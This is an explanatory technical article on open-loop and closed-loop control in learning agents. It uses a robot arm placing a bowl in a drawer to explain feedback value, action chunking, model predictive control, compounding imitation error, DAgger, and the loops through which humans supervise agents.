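# Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Intervention in Learning Agents, and the Modes of Human Oversight

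## Agents, policies and the loops that people can join

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include robot arms, self-driving cars and programs that edit files on request. Some agents carry out a sequence of actions fixed beforehand, which engineers call open-loop operation. Others choose each action based on what has happened so far, which is called closed-loop operation. People who supervise agents have a similar choice between setting rules in advance and leaving the agent to run, or watching it and stepping in.

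*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, contrasts the classical production line with newer machines such as delivery robots and follow-me drones. Engineers design the production line to prevent surprises, and human supervisors fix the rare ones that occur. The newer machines encounter situations that nobody can list in advance, and they cannot rely on a person to resolve each one. How much a person can achieve by intervening depends a good deal on how the agent observes, acts and learns.

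### A bowl, a drawer and a person watching

As an example, a robot arm stands at a kitchen counter with a bowl on top and a closed drawer below. Its task is to open the drawer, put the bowl inside and close the drawer. A camera points down at the scene, and a person stands beside the arm with a stop button and a joystick for driving the arm by hand.

Strictly speaking, the agent is the software that decides how the arm moves, although most people loosely call the whole robot the agent. The environment is everything the software acts on, including the bowl, the drawer, the counter and, by the usual convention, the metal arm. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant.

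The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including where the bowl is, how heavy it is, how far the drawer is open and whether the runners stick. The agent receives only an observation, in this case a camera image and readings of the arm's joint angles. The image does not show the bowl's weight, and the gripper hides the bowl's rim when the rim matters most. Different states can also produce the same image. Murphy's example is a picture of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Similarly, a closed drawer with no bowl in view could mean that the job is done or that the bowl has rolled onto the floor. An agent that uses only the latest image cannot tell these apart, so many agents keep a record or running summary of earlier observations.

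A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In symbols it is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions up to then. For the arm, one action might be a small movement of each joint together with a command to open or close the gripper. The rule can be as simple as a lookup table, but when the input is camera images it is nearly always a neural network, whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) determine how the arm behaves.

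A rollout is one complete run of the policy. If the arm acts ten times a second and needs thirty seconds, the rollout contains 300 actions. Researchers also speak of an episode, and they call the recorded sequence of states and actions a trajectory. Gammelli and colleagues write down how likely a given trajectory is, for the simple case in which the agent can observe the whole state:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

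The first factor covers the starting position, such as where the bowl is. Inside the product, $\pi$ is the policy's contribution, and the last factor is the world's response, such as whether the bowl slips when the gripper closes. To change how the run goes, a person has to change one of these factors. Moving the bowl closer changes the starting position, retraining changes $\pi$, and oiling the drawer's runners changes the world's response. Taking over the joystick replaces $\pi$ with a person for a few steps and leaves the other factors unchanged.

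Rollouts can take place in a simulator or on the real counter, where mistakes such as breaking a bowl are harder to undo. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a simulated run can often restart from a saved state, whereas physical systems generally lack an exact and inexpensive reset.

### Two ways to train the arm

In imitation learning, a demonstrator shows the task and an algorithm trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. Suppose the person uses the joystick to drive the arm through fifty successful runs while the software records each observation with the action the person chose. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats these pairs as an ordinary prediction problem in which the policy predicts the action from the image. An engineer picks a loss function, which measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated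 actions, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce that gap. Inverse reinforcement learning, another branch, first infers the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrations and then looks for a policy that achieves it.

Imitation learning is attractive because people who know a task can usually demonstrate it even if they don't know how to program it, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018). The paper's early example of success is ALVINN, a driving project at Carnegie Mellon University from the 1980s. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of five units and mapped a 30-by-32 input image to one of a set of discrete driving actions, and the system drove itself across North America. A known weakness of the method is that the loss measures errors in situations the demonstrator reached, while the trained policy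 has to cope with situations created by its own earlier actions.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy to increase the total reward over a whole run. In the drawer task, the reward could be 1 when the bowl is in the closed drawer and 0 otherwise. In one family of algorithms, the arm completes a run, the software adds up the reward, and the update makes the actions from high-scoring runs more probable. Designers usually discount later rewards, which favours speed. Murphy calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

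Trial and error has its own problems. When the only reward comes at the end, the algorithm has to work out which of 300 actions led to it. The reward also has to match what people want. If it depended only on the drawer being closed and ignored the bowl, the best policy would be to leave the drawer shut and do nothing. Exploring also means making bad moves on purpose. Gammelli and colleagues list this and the difficulty of designing rewards among the reasons to prefer demonstrations when robots work close to people.

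### Policies that take instructions

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl in the drawer", and turns them into robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, counts a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems that choose from a set of ready-made skills such as "grasp" or "pull". The commands are low-level, typically joint velocities and gripper actions, and the model may also take the robot's own joint readings as input (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026).

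Developers typically start from a model that already relates images to text and extend it to robot control. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) names OpenVLA, Octo and π0.5 as recent systems that combine such pretraining with robot data. The robot training is largely imitation learning. As *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) formulates it, training raises the probability that the model assigns to expert demonstrators' actions, and in practice the model predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. A VLA is therefore a policy in the sense already given, with the instruction as an additional input. The person at the counter can influence the arm by writing a different instruction, which the joystick does not allow.

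A language-model agent that edits files or browses the web fits the same scheme, but it uses text where the arm uses images and joint movements. In *EnvRL* (2026), a web agent's observation can be the content of a page, and its action can be a text command, usually chosen from a list of currently valid commands. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) equates the policy with the model's internal parameters. The history is everything that has passed between the model and the environment so far.

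In the coding agent Codex, for example, the model either requests a tool call, such as a command to run, or writes a message to the user (OpenAI, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). After a request, the surrounding program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message without requesting a tool call. The agent may have changed several files by then, and those changes often matter more than the message. *ProgAgent* (2026) counts workspace files and databases as part of the environment's state, which tool calls can modify. Deleting a database table without a backup is irreversible, like dropping the bowl.

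### Three loops around one drawer

People say that an agent "runs in a loop" and mean at least three different things by it.

In the control loop, the agent observes, acts, and observes the result. If the bowl starts to slip, the next camera image shows the slip, and the next action tightens the grip. The loop runs through the physical world, as *Physical AI* stresses, because the next image has to come from the real bowl. An engineer can open this loop by measuring the positions of the bowl and the drawer once, programming a fixed motion and switching off the camera. If a visitor then nudges the bowl ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it and the arm still completes its motion to the drawer.

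Real machines stack several control loops, so it helps to state which one is meant. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose planner runs at about 10 cycles a second while the flight controller beneath it runs at about 200. They also mention welding robots that work in a carefully arranged factory but still often need feedback to move precisely enough. Likewise, the arm with its camera off may use feedback in every joint to follow the programmed motion, but the loop is still open at the task level because nothing about the bowl affects where the arm goes.

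In the learning loop, the agent's experience changes its policy. Suppose that every night the software trains on the day's rollouts, including the failures. The next morning the arm behaves a little differently and so collects different experience. If the engineers instead train the policy once on a fixed set of recordings and then freeze it, this loop is open. Offline reinforcement learning also learns from a fixed dataset and, as Murphy explains, cannot try an untried action to see what it would do.

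The control loop and the learning loop are easy to confuse because an agent can adapt during a run without learning in this sense. For example, when a coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and fixes the bug, its history changes but its parameters don't, so a fresh session with the same model starts from the same policy. Murphy treats the agent's internal state and its policy parameters as separate processes, the second of which may change more slowly. An agent that writes notes to a file and reads them the next day behaves differently with the same parameters, and whether to call that learning is partly a matter of taste.

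In the supervision loop, a person observes the agent and, as a result, changes an action, an input, a reward or whether the agent keeps running. The person at the counter closes this loop by pressing the stop button when the gripper heads for a wine glass. The loop stays open if someone sets a speed limit in the morning and goes home, or watches all day with no way to intervene. *Physical AI* describes nested feedback at the scales of motor control, the task and slow learning from deployment data, and adds that humans may join by providing goals, demonstrations, supervision and intervention. It does not give people a separate loop, but doing so makes it easier to ask what happens when the person leaves the room and everything else stays the same.

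Each loop can be open or closed whatever the other two are doing. The drawer allows all eight combinations:

| Control | Learning | Supervision | At the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | The arm replays a fixed motion at night in an empty room. |
| Open | Open | Closed | The arm replays the fixed motion, and a person presses stop when the bowl is out of place. |
| Open | Closed | Open | A sensor in the drawer registers whether the bowl arrived, and the software adjusts the motion before the next blind attempt. |
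| Open | Closed | Closed | The arm makes the same blind attempts, but a person watches each one and gives it a score, from which the software learns. |
| Closed | Open | Open | A frozen policy follows the bowl by camera, with nobody on duty. |
| Closed | Open | Closed | A frozen policy follows the bowl by camera, and a person takes the joystick when the arm fumbles. Nobody uses the recordings for training. |
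| Closed | Closed | Open | The policy follows the bowl by camera and trains overnight on the drawer sensor's verdicts, without human help. |
| Closed | Closed | Closed | A person takes the joystick when the arm fumbles, and the corrections go into the next round of training. |

An arm that blindly replays a motion is open-loop on its own, but it forms a closed loop with a person who guards it. The person watches in place of a camera, so the pair can respond to a misplaced bowl only as fast as the person can. The low breakage rate depends on the person, and breakage will rise if the arm is left unattended.

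When a person uses the joystick to rescue a fumbled bowl, what happens to the recording afterwards determines whether the learning loop is open or closed. Someone watching the rescue cannot tell which it is. If the policy is frozen, the person can expect to correct the same fumble again in later weeks. If the next round of training uses the corrections, each rescue also serves as a demonstration, and the fumble may become rarer.

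## Open-loop and closed-loop control

If nobody moves the bowl, the arm with its camera off and the arm that follows the bowl by camera may make exactly the same movements. They differ in what they would have done if somebody had moved it. A recording of one run is not enough to tell which kind of control produced it, so a definition of open-loop and closed-loop control has to cover everything that could have happened during the run.

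Control engineers usually write $u_t$ for the action at step $t$. An open-loop plan for a run of $T$ steps is a sequence

$$u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{T-1}$$

that the planner chooses before the first step and that stays the same whatever happens afterwards. The actions can differ from one step to the next, and the planner can use anything it knows at the start, including a photograph of the counter. A closed-loop policy is a rule that maps each possible history to an action,

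$$u_t = \pi_t(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history, as before.

In *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) treat open-loop plans as policies whose action at each step is the same no matter what the agent has seen. Formally, a policy is open-loop if $\pi_t(h) = \pi_t(h')$ for every step $t$ and every pair of histories $h$ and $h'$. The frozen policy that follows the bowl by camera is therefore closed-loop, because its actions depend on what the camera sees even though its rule is fixed.

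### The value of feedback

Let $V(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy earns on average, $\Pi$ the set of all policies and $\Pi_{\text{OL}}$ the open-loop ones among them. Then

$$V_{\text{CL}} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{OL}}} V(\pi) = V_{\text{OL}}.$$

The inequality holds because every open-loop plan is also a policy, one that ignores its observations, so the search on the left includes every candidate on the right. The difference $V_{\text{CL}} - V_{\text{OL}}$ is the value of feedback, and it is never negative as long as observing carries no penalty. The inequality compares the best policy with the best plan, so it does not apply to a badly trained policy, which can easily do worse than a good plan.

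Murphy gives a small example with two steps and two actions, up and down. Going down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever the agent does next. Going up first leads to one of two states, $s_2$ or $s_3$, with equal probability. In $s_2$ the agent earns 30 by going up again and nothing by going down, and in $s_3$ it is the other way round. There are four fixed plans:

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
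| Up, up | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15 |
| Up, down | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Down, up | 20 |
| Down, down | 20 |

The best open-loop plan starts by going down and earns 20. A closed-loop agent can go up, observe which state it has reached and choose its next action accordingly, which earns 30 every time. Feedback therefore adds 10. The two agents differ in their first move, before either has observed anything, because going up is better only if the agent can observe the result before choosing its next action.

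The value of feedback depends on how good the observation is. Suppose the agent has a camera that identifies the state correctly with probability $p$. Going up and trusting the camera earns $30p$, which beats the safe 20 only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If the camera is right 60% of the time, the best policy is still to go down, and feedback is worth nothing. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives a general bound of this kind. The most that closed-loop control can save over the best open-loop plan depends on the mutual information between the actions and the states, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

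Looking can also take time, energy or money. If each look in Murphy's example reduced the reward by 4, going up would earn 26 and remain the better choice. If each look reduced it by 12, going up would earn 18 and the agent should go down. For such cases, Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, developed an algorithm that learns when to observe and when to take several actions without observing.

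Feedback may or may not keep becoming more valuable as runs get longer. In the classic control theory case, with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, its advantage grows in proportion to the length of the run, because noise keeps pushing the system off course and a controller that sees the effect can partly undo it. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues change only the sensor, making its signal stronger for larger actions, so that an action of zero produces a reading of pure noise. The bowl's weight is a bit like this, because the arm can feel it only while lifting.

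For a system with a one-dimensional state and action, the advantage of a closed-loop policy over the best open-loop plan provably depends on how informative the readings are. If they are poor enough, no policy can beat the best plan by more than a fixed amount, however long the run. In an intermediate range, the best policy's advantage grows with the length of the run, but a common shortcut called certainty-equivalent control does not achieve this growth. It estimates the state and acts as if the estimate were exact. When the estimate is near zero, the controller takes a tiny action and gets a nearly useless reading, so its estimate barely changes. Although the controller is closed-loop by definition, it gradually comes to behave like an open-loop plan. Adding an occasional larger action, purely to get a better reading, restores the growing advantage.

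### What a fixed plan loses and saves

If the dynamics are deterministic and known, and the starting state is also known, a fixed plan can earn as much reward as the best closed-loop policy. That policy would produce only one possible run, and replaying its actions gives the same states and the same reward. In Murphy's example, if going up always led to $s_2$, the plan "up, up" would earn 30 and feedback would add nothing. The starting state matters because even a perfectly predictable arm will miss a bowl that isn't where the plan assumed. Randomness is also harmless when the same next action is best whatever happens.

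A fixed plan also has practical advantages. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it needs no sensors while it runs and can act at high frequency, since it never waits for a measurement. It is also much smaller than a closed-loop policy. If each step offers two actions and returns a yes-or-no observation, a ten-step plan consists of ten choices, while a closed-loop policy needs a choice for every history it might encounter, or 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 choices.

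An open-loop plan is smaller than a closed-loop rule, but the best one can be harder to find. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study agents that plan in blocks of $K$ steps in a world with finitely many states. Finding the best fixed sequence for a block is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the agent can see the state at each step, a standard backward calculation finds the best rule in roughly $K|S|^2|A|$ operations, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This calculation can choose an action for each state separately, whereas a fixed sequence must use the same action for every state the agent might be in at that step. With deterministic dynamics and a known start, there is only one such state, so this difficulty disappears.

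Eberhard and colleagues use that simpler setting to learn plans by trial and error. Their method relies on Pontryagin's principle, a result from the 1960s theory of optimal control. The learner runs its current list of actions on the real system and records the states. It then works backwards from the end, calculating how much a small change in the state at each step would have changed the later reward. If $f$ gives the next state and $r$ the reward, this sensitivity $\lambda_t$ and the resulting gradient for each action are

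$$\lambda_t = \nabla_s r(s_t,u_t) + \nabla_s f(s_t,u_t)\,\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_{u_t} J = \nabla_u r(s_t,u_t) + \nabla_u f(s_t,u_t)\,\lambda_{t+1},$$

where $J$ is the total reward. Each action then moves a little in the direction that increases $J$, and the cycle repeats. The learner does not know $f$ exactly, so it estimates the derivatives from a rough model or from slightly varied runs.

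Eberhard and colleagues first tested their open-loop learner on swinging a pendulum up to the vertical. A conventional planner that simulated the whole run in its own model succeeded reliably only when the model was exact. The open-loop learner succeeded despite considerable errors in the model, because it took the states from the real system and used the model only for the derivatives. They then tested it on two simulated walking robots with randomly varied starting positions. Over runs of 100 steps, the learned plans did about as well as closed-loop policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm.

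I don't think this shows that walking needs no feedback, because the runs were short and only the starting position was random. Eberhard and colleagues say that open-loop control works over long runs only if disturbances are small and the system does not amplify them. For example, an ordinary fixed plan cannot keep a pendulum balanced upright, because the slightest deviation grows until the pendulum falls.

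### Adding corrections to a plan

Much of engineering uses a plan and feedback together. The planner first works out a nominal run, meaning the actions $\bar u_t$ and states $\bar s_t$ that would occur without noise. During the real run, the controller adds a correction proportional to the deviation:

$$u_t = \bar u_t + K_t\,(s_t - \bar s_t).$$

If the bowl is two centimetres to the left of where the plan expects it, the gripper shifts left by an amount that the matrix $K_t$ determines. If nothing deviates from the plan, the correction is zero.

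How much the correction adds depends on the size of the noise, $\epsilon$. According to *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), the nominal plan alone comes within order $\epsilon^2$ of the lowest possible expected cost, and adding feedback makes the cost vary less from run to run. In *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Parunandi and colleagues (2020) show that the plan with its linear correction comes within order $\epsilon^4$. If the noise halves, the plan's excess expected cost falls to about a quarter without the correction and about a sixteenth with it.

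These results apply to small noise and smooth dynamics. They explain why a good plan can need little correction from feedback in a well-arranged factory. They are less helpful when a visitor pushes the bowl ten centimetres aside, or when the gripper touches the rim and the forces change abruptly. Wang and colleagues recommend computing a new plan whenever the deviation becomes large.

### Boilers and action chunks

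A central-heating boiler on a timer is a standard example of open-loop control. It burns from six to eight in the morning whether the house is cold or warm. Using a clock does not make the control closed-loop, because an open-loop plan can assign different actions to different times. If the boiler also has a thermostat that keeps the water from overheating, control of the water temperature is closed-loop, but control of the room temperature is still open-loop.

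A boiler that burns longer when an outdoor sensor detects frost is harder to classify. It is closed-loop by the definition above, because its actions depend on something observed since the start. Many engineers would call this feedforward and group it with open-loop control, because nothing measures the room temperature. The boiler therefore doesn't respond when an open window cools the room.

Most VLAs also fall somewhere in between, because they predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and execute it before taking a new observation. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions the model generates at once, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out before it observes and predicts again. The robot runs open-loop within a chunk and closed-loop from one chunk to the next.

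The execution horizon can change without retraining. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) tests a model that predicts 50 actions at a time, using the same trained weights with a new observation after every 1, 25 or 50 actions. At ten actions a second, 50 actions take five seconds. If someone moved the bowl just after an observation, the arm would spend most of those five seconds reaching for the wrong place.

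With real models, looking after every 25 actions can be worse than looking after every 50, although in principle it cannot be, since the agent could ignore the extra observation. Each new chunk requires another run of a large network, and consecutive chunks may not fit together smoothly, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* notes. For example, a model might start to pass an obstacle on the left and then prefer the right one chunk later. Apart from reaction time, chunking also affects how small errors build up over a run.

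Several recent methods vary the execution horizon during the task. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) estimates it for each chunk from the model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. The resulting chunks are longer when the arm moves through free space and shorter when it grasps or places something. *Continue or Replan?* (2026) trains the robot to decide how much of a chunk to use, rewarding both success and fewer predictions. It argues that a robot on a fixed schedule may not get a new observation just before a delicate step. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has the model check its own chunk action by action and cut it off at the first action that fails. All of these methods help the robot look at moments that are likely to matter, but a robot that sets the horizon at the start of a chunk still cannot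 react to a surprise in the middle of it.

### Plans learned from closed-loop trials

A fixed plan can be learned from a great deal of feedback. Eberhard and colleagues' learner observes every state during training and adjusts its plan after each attempt, but it executes the finished plan without observing the state. Its learning is therefore closed-loop, while its control is open-loop.

It is risky to take such a plan directly from recordings of an agent that was reacting. Suppose an expert plays Murphy's example many times, always going up first and then choosing correctly. Half of the recordings contain the actions "up, up" and half contain "up, down", and all end with a reward of 30. Scoring the sequences by their average reward would give 30 for both, but each is worth 15 when executed blindly. The expert chose "up, up" only when it was going to work, and the list of actions does not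 show that.

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, analyse this problem for algorithms that learn the value of action chunks from recorded data. The estimates are unbiased if the recorded actions did not depend on the states reached within the chunk, and can otherwise be wrong. One remedy is to choose a chunk, execute only its first action, and then observe the new state before choosing again. This works in Murphy's example, where 30 is the right value for going up and then reacting, though not for the plan "up, up". Li and colleagues prove that it works more generally only under certain conditions on the data. Their own algorithm scores long chunks but trains the policy to produce shorter ones, and it beat earlier methods on the six hardest environments in a benchmark of long simulated tasks.

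### Replanning at every step

Model predictive control is a widely used method that plans the next several steps, executes only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Murphy lists it as "open loop planning", while Eberhard and colleagues call it a closed-loop method. They are describing different parts of it. The system as a whole is closed-loop because the actions it takes depend on what it observes. But each time it plans, it compares fixed sequences of actions without taking into account that it will make further observations.

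In Murphy's example, the planner first compares the four fixed sequences, finds values of 15, 15, 20 and 20, and goes down. It then observes the new state and plans again, but it can no longer get the 30. It earns 20, the same as the best open-loop plan, even though it observed the state at every step. Replanning never does harm if the model is correct and reaches to the end of the task, because the planner can always choose the rest of the old plan, but it doesn't guarantee any of the value of feedback.

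Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this distinction with a maze. The agent can take a safe exit worth 0.33 or try for a goal worth 1, which is in one of two places. A wrong guess loses 1. Visiting a cue reveals the right place, but the agent then resumes from a random location, so the correct next move depends on where it lands. Planners with an incentive to gather information could not reliably reach the goal when they compared only fixed sequences of actions. Planners that could adapt their later actions to later states, but had no such incentive, did not seek out the cue. The methods that combined the incentive with the ability to adapt solved the maze.

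The maze was designed so that fixed sequences would perform poorly, but they perform better in many practical tasks. Murphy notes that model predictive control is popular where the dynamics are deterministic and the actions continuous. In such tasks, unexpected outcomes come mostly from errors in the model, and frequent replanning deals with many of them.

### A script written in advance

A language-model agent can write a whole script, run it and read the output only at the end. If the script is a plain list of commands, it is an open-loop plan. Suppose the script copies a database table and then deletes the original. If the copy fails and nothing stops the script, the deletion goes ahead.

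Adding a line that counts the rows in the copy and stops the script if any are missing turns the script into a closed-loop policy, because whether the deletion happens now depends on something observed during the run. The model still wrote everything in advance, but it wrote a rule instead of a fixed list of actions. The script can only handle the failures that the model wrote checks for. An agent such as Codex, which goes back to the model after every command, can also respond to unexpected error messages.

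## How small errors grow when a learned policy runs on its own

A policy trained by imitation, like a script written in advance, performs badly in situations that nobody prepared it for. Its camera may show that the gripper has drifted off course, but nearly all its training recordings show a gripper on course.

### Mistakes that no demonstration covers

Suppose the person at the kitchen counter always lowers the gripper straight over the bowl's rim, so that in all fifty recordings the rim sits midway between the gripper's fingers. The trained policy makes a small mistake on the way and arrives two centimetres too far left. None of the recordings contains an image with the rim off-centre like this, so the policy's next action is little better than a guess. That action may move the gripper further left, where the images resemble the recordings even less.

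Statisticians call this covariate shift. The inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from those in its training data, although the right answer to each input stays the same. This also happens in ordinary prediction, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, but there the model's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. In control, the policy causes the shift itself. A misplaced gripper, for example, changes every later image. The growth of small mistakes through this process is called compounding error.

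More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by imitating a nearly perfect planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The imitator sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, because no demonstration showed how to get out of that position. Its score stopped improving even when the planner supplied more data.

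The shift can be worse when a policy receives its own previous action as an input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A driver who is braking is almost always still braking a moment later, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy that relies on it does well on recordings, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the input for the next decision, and the car keeps braking.

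### A bound that grows with the square of the run

Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the $T$ steps of the demonstrator's own runs. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a run. Ross and Bagnell proved in an earlier paper that behaviour cloning satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

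where $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator.

The proof is short if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. If the policy and the demonstrator start from the same position and face the same random events, their runs are identical until the policy first chooses a different action. The policy is still in a state that the demonstrator also reached when it makes that choice, so the error rate $\epsilon$ measured on the demonstrator's runs applies. Adding up the chances over $T$ steps gives a probability of at most $T\epsilon$ that a run contains any such departure. The training data don't cover what happens afterwards, so the bound uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every step of the run, which totals at most $T$. Multiplying this total by the probability of a departure gives $T \times T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

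For a run of 100 steps with an error chance of 0.001 per step, the probability of at least one error is about 9.5%. If the first error is never repaired and every step from then on is lost, the average number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

If the policy repairs each error at once, it loses only the step on which the error occurs, or 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps on average. The two cases move further apart as the run gets longer:

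| Steps in the run | Lost steps, errors repaired at once | Lost steps, first error never repaired | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 41.0 | 90 |

The last row shows the drawer task, which takes 300 actions. An arm that is right 99.9% of the time on the recordings could still lose 41 of its 300 steps. The bound is about twice the loss in the unrepaired case because it counts the whole run as lost when an error occurs, while the first error comes on average about halfway through.

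Nothing smaller than $T^2$ works for every task. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, the model is given the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own last prediction. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 mistakes per sequence.

### DAgger

If the trouble is that the recordings lack the states the policy reaches, the demonstrator can supply the right actions for those states. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

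1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

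In the early rounds, the demonstrator's action can also replace the policy's at some randomly chosen steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend whole runs in states a better one would never visit.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much harm one wrong action can do. Let $\mu$ be the largest amount that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare the demonstrator's run with one in which the policy takes the first step and the demonstrator does the rest, then with one in which the policy takes the first two steps, and so on until the policy does everything. Each change hands one more action to the policy, in a state that the policy itself has reached. If the action differs from the demonstrator's, it adds at most $\mu$. Over the whole run,

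$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the policy's own states.

This is the assumption of recoverability. When the gripper nudges the bowl aside, a competent person needs a few extra steps to pick it up, so $\mu$ is small. When the bowl falls and breaks, the rest of the run is lost and $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. In the 100-step example, the bound is 0.1 if $\mu$ is 1, 0.5 if it is 5, and 10 if it is 100. DAgger trains the policy to recover, which helps only where recovery is possible.

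DAgger can make the error rate small on the policy's own states. In each round, the learner sees new states, which depend on the policy it has just produced. Under technical conditions on the loss, retraining on all the data collected so far keeps the average error over the rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies produced along the way must therefore do about that well on its own states. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $\mu T$. If no available policy can match the demonstrator on the collected data, the error stays high however many rounds there are.

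Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more laps because those laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In the Mario game, DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck from obstacles after meeting them in later rounds.

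Step 3 is awkward for a person because a DAgger demonstrator has to name the right action while the policy does something else. Steering a kart, for example, is harder when the kart doesn't respond. Spencer and colleagues call the method impractical in many settings for this reason. The robot must also carry out the actions of a half-trained policy, which is less tolerable near a shelf of glasses than in a game. Later methods let the person take over the controls instead.

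### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These bounds count an action as either the same as the demonstrator's or different, which makes sense for a game controller with four buttons. But a robot's joint can turn by any amount. If the demonstrator turns it by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.01, the actions count as different, and this will happen at practically every step. The error rate $\epsilon$ is then close to 1, and a bound of about $T^2$ is useless because the total cost cannot exceed $T$.

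The natural alternative is to measure how far apart the actions are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small distances can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that look easy to control. Their demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable, in the sense that two runs with the same sequence of actions draw together even if they start in different places, and it is also stable with the demonstrator in control. Yet for any learning algorithm that produces a smooth policy of the usual simple kind, there is a task on which the error in action is at least a constant times

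$$1.05^T \times (\text{achievable error on the demonstrator's states}),$$

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and over two million for 300. A policy counts as simple here if it uses only the current state and any randomness in it is the same in every state.

The proof uses two possible worlds that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. Suppose a machine can move forwards and sideways, and the demonstrations that might reveal its dynamics contain only forward motion. A sideways deviation $x$ leads the policy to respond with a sideways action $ax$, for some number $a$ that it has had no chance to learn. With one choice of constants in the construction, copying the demonstrator's forward behaviour has this effect on a sideways deviation at each step:

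- In world A, it is multiplied by $1.5 + a$.
- In world B, it is multiplied by $a - 0.875$.

The demonstrator in world A uses $a = -1.5$ and the demonstrator in world B uses $a = 0.875$, and each removes the deviation in one step. But using A's value in B multiplies the deviation by −2.375. The best single value for both worlds is $a = -0.3125$, which still increases the size of the deviation by almost 19% per step in each. After 30 steps, a deviation of one millimetre grows to 17 centimetres.

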